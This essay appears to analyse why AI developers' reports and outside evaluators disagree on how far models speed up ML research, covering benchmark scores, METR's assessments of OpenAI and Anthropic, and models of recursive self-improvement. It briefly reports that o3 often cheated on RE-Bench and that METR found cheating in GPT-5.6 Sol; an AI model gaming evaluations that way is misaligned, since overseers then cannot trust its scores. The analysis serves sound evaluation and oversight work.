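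Sol is also far behind the best human solution on NanoGPT. It reduced training time by 9.7%, while the best human solution reduced it by 72%. This comparison may understate what Sol achieved in its best attempt, because its score may be an average that includes failed attempts. For example, an agent that saved 70% of the time in one attempt out of seven and nothing in the others would score 10%. OpenAI cautions that the test uses a very small training setup and doesn't show that a model could design and run pretraining at the scale of OpenAI's largest models.

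The company is similarly cautious about post-training. Sol and Terra beat GPT-5.5, but they often relied on a narrow set of strategies. Models that spent more effort on reasoning sometimes focused too much on the target benchmark and got a worse result. A coding model rarely has this problem with hidden tests, because it can't see the score it is trying to raise.

### A small model that codes well

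Luna's results suggest that models with similar coding ability can differ in ML ability. On coding, Luna was 3.3 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, almost level on DeepSWE and 0.9 points behind on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It also matched GPT-5.5 on debugging, but it was 7 points behind on KernelGen and 9 points behind on PostTrainBench Lite. The RSI Index doesn't show this difference, since Luna scores slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on it.

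Luna and Sol seem to have had similar post-training, which makes comparing them even more interesting. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Sol post-trained Luna after a researcher gave Sol a short, fairly vague prompt through Codex. The researcher told Sol to find suitable training settings, choose GPUs, start the training script and check that everything was running properly.

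OpenAI employee Jason Liu later explained that Sol had adapted an existing training recipe for the smaller model rather than inventing one, and that most of the settings came from Sol's own post-training. He estimated that the work would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. This is still impressive research engineering, but it is closer to adapting existing software than to designing an experiment.

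If the released Luna came from that run, it was a smaller base model given a version of Sol's post-training. Luna's scores on the three coding benchmarks were 92% to 97% of Sol's. On the ML tests, its scores were 74% of Sol's on debugging, 59% on PostTrainBench Lite, 37% on KernelGen and 17% on NanoGPT. The pattern also holds when comparing odds of success instead of ratios of scores. Sol's odds of solving a task were 2.1 times Luna's on debugging, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 times on the coding benchmarks.

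One explanation is that reinforcement learning can bring a small model close to a large one at coding, while ML work depends more on the base model. In that case, a developer could raise coding scores a lot without a proportional gain in research engineering. Another is that Luna may have had less training on ML work, since an adapted recipe can use a different number of steps or mixture of tasks. OpenAI hasn't published the information needed to check this.

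Terra, by contrast, scored below Sol on all three coding benchmarks but slightly above it on PostTrainBench Lite and nearly 5 points above it on NanoGPT. Small differences in coding scores between models in one family don't reliably predict differences in their ML scores.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used the same five tests for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states Astra's debugging score, 78.05%, but shows its other four scores only in charts. It describes Astra's kernel work as strong and its NanoGPT result as better than Sol's.

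A score of 78.05% is 32 of the 41 bugs, and Sol's 68.3% is 28. The four-bug gain is modest, and on a test this small, chance could easily produce it between two equally good models, although using the same bugs for both makes the comparison somewhat more reliable. OpenAI considers the gain meaningful but places Astra below the score it treats as indicating High capability in self-improvement.

Whether this gain is in proportion to Astra's coding gain depends on which coding test we use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, compares Astra with Sol on the four coding tests below. The last row adds the debugging scores, which come from OpenAI's Astra card and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 announcement:

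| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Share of remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 1.4 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 47.5 | 53.3 | 5.8 | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3 | 57.9 | 20.6 | 33% |
| Internal database migration | 42.7 | 63.9 | 21.2 | 37% |
| Internal Research Debugging | 68.3 | 78.05 | 9.8 | 31% |

The debugging gain is seven times as large as the gain on DeepSWE and less than half as large as the gain on database migration. A company or a sceptic could therefore make transfer look strong or weak by choosing which coding benchmark to compare it with. Gains vary so much between coding benchmarks that a single number for "coding improvement" would mean little.

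The card also includes a result from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. In its ReproBAIT test, an agent has to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra with fewer refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. The tasks require ML engineering in an unfamiliar scientific field, and Astra's 14-point gain is larger than its gain on debugging. But six tasks is a very small sample, and an agent can reach high performance with a method that differs from the paper's.

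A newer model doesn't always do better at ML research engineering, even when the best model in its generation does. OpenAI later added results for two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and both scored slightly lower than their GPT-5.6 predecessors on debugging. GPT-6 Sol also did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on KernelGen, while the two Luna models scored about the same.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

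OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents perform in the company's own research, where people choose the tasks and can step in. Benchmarks instead give an agent a fixed task to complete without help. OpenAI announced in the 6 September publication that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

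By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent running day and night counts as three workers, and the ratio doesn't measure how much of the research agents did. The median member of the organisation used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

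OpenAI also had an AI system classify its researchers' agent sessions. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty, which OpenAI measured by how long a task would take a person. But a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. An agent that succeeds after a researcher corrects it is useful, but it would probably fail the same task on a benchmark that allows no help.

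These success rates leave out sessions with an unclear outcome. Outcomes are easier to classify for well-defined engineering work than for exploratory experiments, so the excluded sessions may include many of the hardest research tasks. The success rate can also rise without any change in the model if researchers learn to delegate more suitable tasks and give clearer instructions.

OpenAI's breakdown of how researchers use agents is more informative about the type of work. It divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, most agent output went into research and infrastructure code. By August, all categories had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the output. Planning takes far fewer words than programming, so its share would be small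 even if agents did a lot of it. However, OpenAI reports that people still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

Agents seem to have helped most with debugging. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main support channels. Coding RL could plausibly produce this benefit, since fixing broken infrastructure is a lot like fixing software.

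Researchers are also writing more code and running more experiments. OpenAI recorded its highest number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but its computing power had also grown substantially. The company doesn't expect overall research progress to rise as fast as these figures. As agents take over the easier tasks, researchers spend more time on those hardest to automate, which limit the speed of the whole project.

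### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports on a suite with six kinds of tasks: writing fast kernels (the low-level routines that run on chips), forecasting, reinforcement learning on text, speeding up the training of a language model, reinforcement learning for a four-legged robot, and writing a compiler. The compiler task is ordinary, if difficult, software engineering, while the others are closer to ML research engineering. The next model, Opus 4.6, saturated the suite, so it could no longer measure improvement in later models. Anthropic then relied more on staff surveys and measures of its own research.

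One task continued to show large gains. In May 2025, Anthropic's best model made the language-model training code run about 3 times as fast. By April 2026, the speed-up was about 52 times. This 17-fold increase doesn't mean that Claude had become 17 times as good at ML engineering, because speed-ups multiply. For example, an agent that finds three independent changes, with speed-ups of 4, 4 and 3.25 times, makes the code run 52 times as fast, while an agent that finds only the first makes it run 4 times as fast.

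The choice of scale also affects how large an improvement looks. OpenAI's NanoGPT formula would turn a 3-fold speed-up into a score of 67% and a 52-fold speed-up into 98%. Sol's 9.7% corresponds to a speed-up of only 1.1 times, far below Anthropic's figures. The two results can't show which company's models are better at this work, because the companies start from different code, and it is far easier to speed up an inefficient program than one that experts have already optimised.

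Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers a much wider range of work. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result could be off if Claude rates its own role inaccurately.

How much of the work Claude leads depends heavily on what "leads" means. The Decoder reports that in June, Anthropic put the human share of directional decisions in the single digits for the work Claude handles between major breakthroughs. By that measure, Claude seems to lead much more than 26% of the work. But a person who makes very few of the decisions on a project can still be in charge of it, particularly if those decisions determine what the project is for.

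Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, which is compatible with the 26% figure. If 26% of the index meant 26% of working time, and Claude did its share instantly, the remaining work would take 74% as long as before, so research would be 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to cut working time in half, and checking its work would use up some of the time saved.

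Google DeepMind reports results on METR's RE-Bench, which has some advantages over a company's private benchmark because it comes with human results and other developers can run the same tests. But o3 often cheated on RE-Bench, so a developer's score is hard to interpret unless the developer explains how it looked for cheating and how it scored the runs where it found any.

### The missing training data

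The developers don't disclose the mix of tasks they used in reinforcement learning, so the gains could come entirely from direct practice at ML tasks, with no transfer from coding.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't disclose how much of their models' training used ML tasks. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards, this training is meant to teach the models to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. The cards don't give the number of coding tasks, ML tasks or training steps.

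Some of the training may well have involved ML work. OpenAI lists information that its "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among the data sources for GPT-5.6. That could cover anything from ratings of chatbot answers to complete records of ML experiments. OpenAI's researchers now produce large numbers of agent sessions every day, many of which clearly succeed or fail. These sessions would be valuable training data, but the company doesn't disclose whether it uses them.

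In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI mentions "targeted training for professional environments" and also credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Any of these could have raised Astra's ML scores.

OpenAI suggests that the cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol may partly reflect "training intended to increase persistence". On Kaggle competitions and open research questions, agents often did worse because they stopped too soon, so a more persistent model would probably do better even if it had learned nothing new about ML. GPT-5.6 Sol might have learned persistence from coding tasks, office work or ML experiments, but OpenAI doesn't specify which.

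## Why do developers' reports and outside measurements disagree?

Developers' reports and outside measurements mostly agree on the most important question. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and doesn't reach Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI placed the whole GPT-5.6 family below High, the next level down. METR therefore ruled out less than OpenAI did, since a model can be High without being Critical. The two judgements also aren't fully independent, because METR relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores. OpenAI had the legal right to block METR's conclusions about risk if they were based on non-public information, and METR asks readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

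Developers and outside evaluators disagree about narrower claims, and sometimes the developer's claim is the more cautious one. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's public report had understated how much faster its models were improving.

### A research intern and a 15-minute horizon

OpenAI says that its "research intern" can complete some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam reads one of OpenAI's own charts as showing an 80% time horizon of roughly 15 minutes on real research tasks without human help.

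### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes it as the point at which AI help doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it judged the model to be below an earlier version of this threshold.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with that judgement but criticised the evidence for it. Opus 4.5 had scored close to the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic's case depended on a staff survey. The model counted as below the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive. The result would have been the same if a quarter of respondents had thought it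 could do a junior researcher's job. Greenblatt thought that even a quarter would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

Greenblatt would have been much less sure of Anthropic's conclusion if he had relied on the system card alone. He also used METR's time horizons and assumed that Opus 4.5 was not a huge leap from earlier models. He asked Anthropic to add tasks that take a person a week or two, publish the exact survey questions, and make sure respondents had used the model for more than a week or two.

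Anthropic's next major report, its February risk report, drew similar complaints. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a lot before fully automating it.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but hadn't yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate of the overall speedup was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of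 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

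METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on 5 November. Its main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on AECI about 1.9 times as fast as before. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to newer, unreleased models that METR included.

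The estimate depends a lot on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range of estimates from different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and the result METR got when it added other companies' models.

| Source of the estimate | Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report, August | Overall pace of research | Less than 2 |
| METR, from the private August report | One of Anthropic's indicators | 1.97 |
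| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | AECI | 1.7 |
| METR, November | AECI, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, November | Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, November | Other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| METR, November | Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that more hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR tentatively estimates that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI contributed 80% of the extra 0.9, the pace without AI help would have been about 1.2.

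Anthropic now largely agrees with METR. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. As Zinner reports, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

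### Could the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubled pace doesn't mean that AI progress will keep accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which can help with the search. Progress accelerates by itself if

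$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here *C* is AI capability and *Ȧ* is the rate at which algorithms improve. Each *ε* is an elasticity, the percentage change in its first quantity caused by a 1% increase in its second.

Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of further improvement by 0.4%. It also raises AI capability by 0.5%, and each 1% increase in capability raises the rate by 0.8%. The total effect on the rate is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8%, which is less than 1%, so percentage growth slows as the algorithms get better. If AI became more useful to researchers, so that each 1% increase in capability raised the rate by 1.4%, the total would be 1.1% and percentage growth would speed up on its own.

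Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9% per point, compared with 4.0 at 15%. But the 9% estimate is based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which METR has found hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues also think the increase per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

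Their model includes several bottlenecks that could weaken the loop. If agents can write code but can't judge which experiments are worth running, progress will still depend on the number of human researchers. If each new idea needs a large experiment, progress will depend on computing power. Benchmarks that give the agent a score to improve and a budget wouldn't reveal either problem.

Other outside analysts disagree about how close the loop is to sustaining itself. Naam estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that each point of capability would have to help about 1.7 times as much as it does now. The two models may not define strength in the same way, but Naam is clearly more sceptical. According to noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also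 doubt that an explosion is near. They find that each unit of progress takes more resources than it used to, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counters that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from poor to excellent in a few years, partly through persistence. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about that.

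### Closed scores and open questions

METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks. It warns that AECI may exaggerate the acceleration because it focuses on tasks with verifiable answers, but also says that growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. RLVR also uses verifiable tasks, so a developer that did more of this training could see AECI rise quickly even if its models made little progress on open questions.

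Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 open questions, and expert reviewers rejected both of the papers it wrote. This is compatible with rapid progress on AECI, because the two results measure very different work. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI development, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. They add that AI could become very good at certain kinds of optimisation without being able to find every kind of algorithmic improvement.

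Differences in the type of task can't explain the other two disputes. Naam and OpenAI describe the same company's research tasks, and METR got its figure of 1.97 from Anthropic's own indicator.

### Reliable success and occasional success

Different standards of success explain much more of Naam's disagreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's time horizon for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. On the usual curve, those two values imply that every doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third:

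$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 4 \times \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{\log_2(t/t_{80})}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *t*₈₀ is the 80% time horizon. The factor of 4 is the odds at an 80% success rate.

If the curve for OpenAI's agents had the same slope and their 80% horizon were 15 minutes, their 50% horizon would be about 2 hours 40 minutes. They would still complete about 22% of tasks that take a person three working days (24 hours). OpenAI claims only that its system can do some research tasks of that length, so its statement and Naam's could both be true. The slope comes from an older Anthropic model on METR's software tasks, so the 22% is only an illustration.

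A gap remains after this correction. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 11 hours at a 50% success rate, which would be roughly one hour at 80% on the same curve. That is still four times Naam's figure. Part of the difference may arise because OpenAI's real research is messier than METR's tasks, or because some sessions used older models.

This curve doesn't measure whether an expert would accept a paper. Kirgis and colleagues' agents finished both papers, so they would have received full marks on a benchmark that counted completed papers.

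Different success standards also can't explain the dispute over Anthropic's pace. If the slope of the success curve is the same for old and new models, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens their time horizons by the same factor, so the horizons' growth rate doesn't change.

### With or without a person's help

OpenAI defines its research intern as working with people, while Naam asks what agents can do alone. In OpenAI's data, a person intervened in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. If agents succeeded on 70% of all such tasks, fewer than 35% of the tasks would be successes without intervention. The agents would then exceed a 50% standard only if successes with help counted. Agents might have completed some of the other tasks without the help they received, so 35% isn't an upper limit on what they can do alone.

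Human help also helps explain METR's findings at Anthropic. Employees told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An agent with poor judgement about experiments can still save a researcher with good judgement a lot of time. Coding RL could therefore speed up ML research considerably even if it didn't teach a model to choose good experiments.

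This explanation doesn't apply to the disagreement over Anthropic's August report, because both sides estimated the pace of research by people and AI together.

### Staff and models as judges

The largest estimates come from developers' own staff. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is twice what employees reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity isn't the same as company productivity.

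The employees could be right about their own work without contradicting METR. Suppose a team does half of a project 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed. The project then takes 54% as long as before, so the team finishes it only 1.8 times as fast.

Counting code avoids relying on developers' opinions but requires other assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, assuming a line of code is as useful as before. If AI-written code needs twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as much code does only four times as much. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

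Developers also use their own models to judge work done by models of the same family. Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's share of its research, and OpenAI used an AI system to classify its agents' sessions. If these ratings were too generous, both results would look better than they should. But Naam used OpenAI's figures too, so the same bias would make his 15-minute figure too high. Self-rating explains why Greenblatt and METR distrusted the evidence in Anthropic's earlier reports, but not why two readers of the same results reach different conclusions.

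### What a model can do and how fast models improve

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol concerns what the model can do, while its conclusion about Anthropic concerns how fast models improve. AI can double the pace of research long before it can run a research programme by itself, and a model could be very capable without its successors arriving any faster.

This distinction also explains an apparent contradiction in Anthropic's documents. On 9 November, the day before the filing, the company said in its card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The card is about one model, while the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

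But Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign yet of AI progress accelerating, and METR's figure of 1.9 counts directly against that claim. The blogger thezvi suggests a reason in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Based on released models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but the unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

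### How far to trust internal measurements

Access to unreleased models is the best reason to take internal measurements seriously. The Indian Express reports that METR's data covered three recent unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Outsiders could not have measured them. Internal tasks can also be more realistic than public benchmarks. For example, the bugs in OpenAI's debugging test held up real experiments, and their solutions aren't on public websites where a model might have learned them during pretraining.

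The same secrecy makes the results hard to check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on private test suites, internal monitoring and the staff survey. Developers also replace tests when models near the maximum score, which is sensible but makes it harder to track progress over several years. An outsider can't tell whether a new test is harder in general or only harder for the previous model.

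Commercial interest could bias developers' figures in either direction. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR reported, and evidence of rapid progress might attract investors. But reaching its safety threshold commits the company to stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development, which gives it a reason to report a lower figure. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends somewhat on AI companies for access to their models and free usage.

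METR's inside access only partly solves the problem. It submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what is driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster. METR says the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

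METR saw separate data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, which might help to show what kind of training produced Anthropic's progress. Anthropic redacted the detailed description of those data, so the public version of the report doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, or how much of that training used code.
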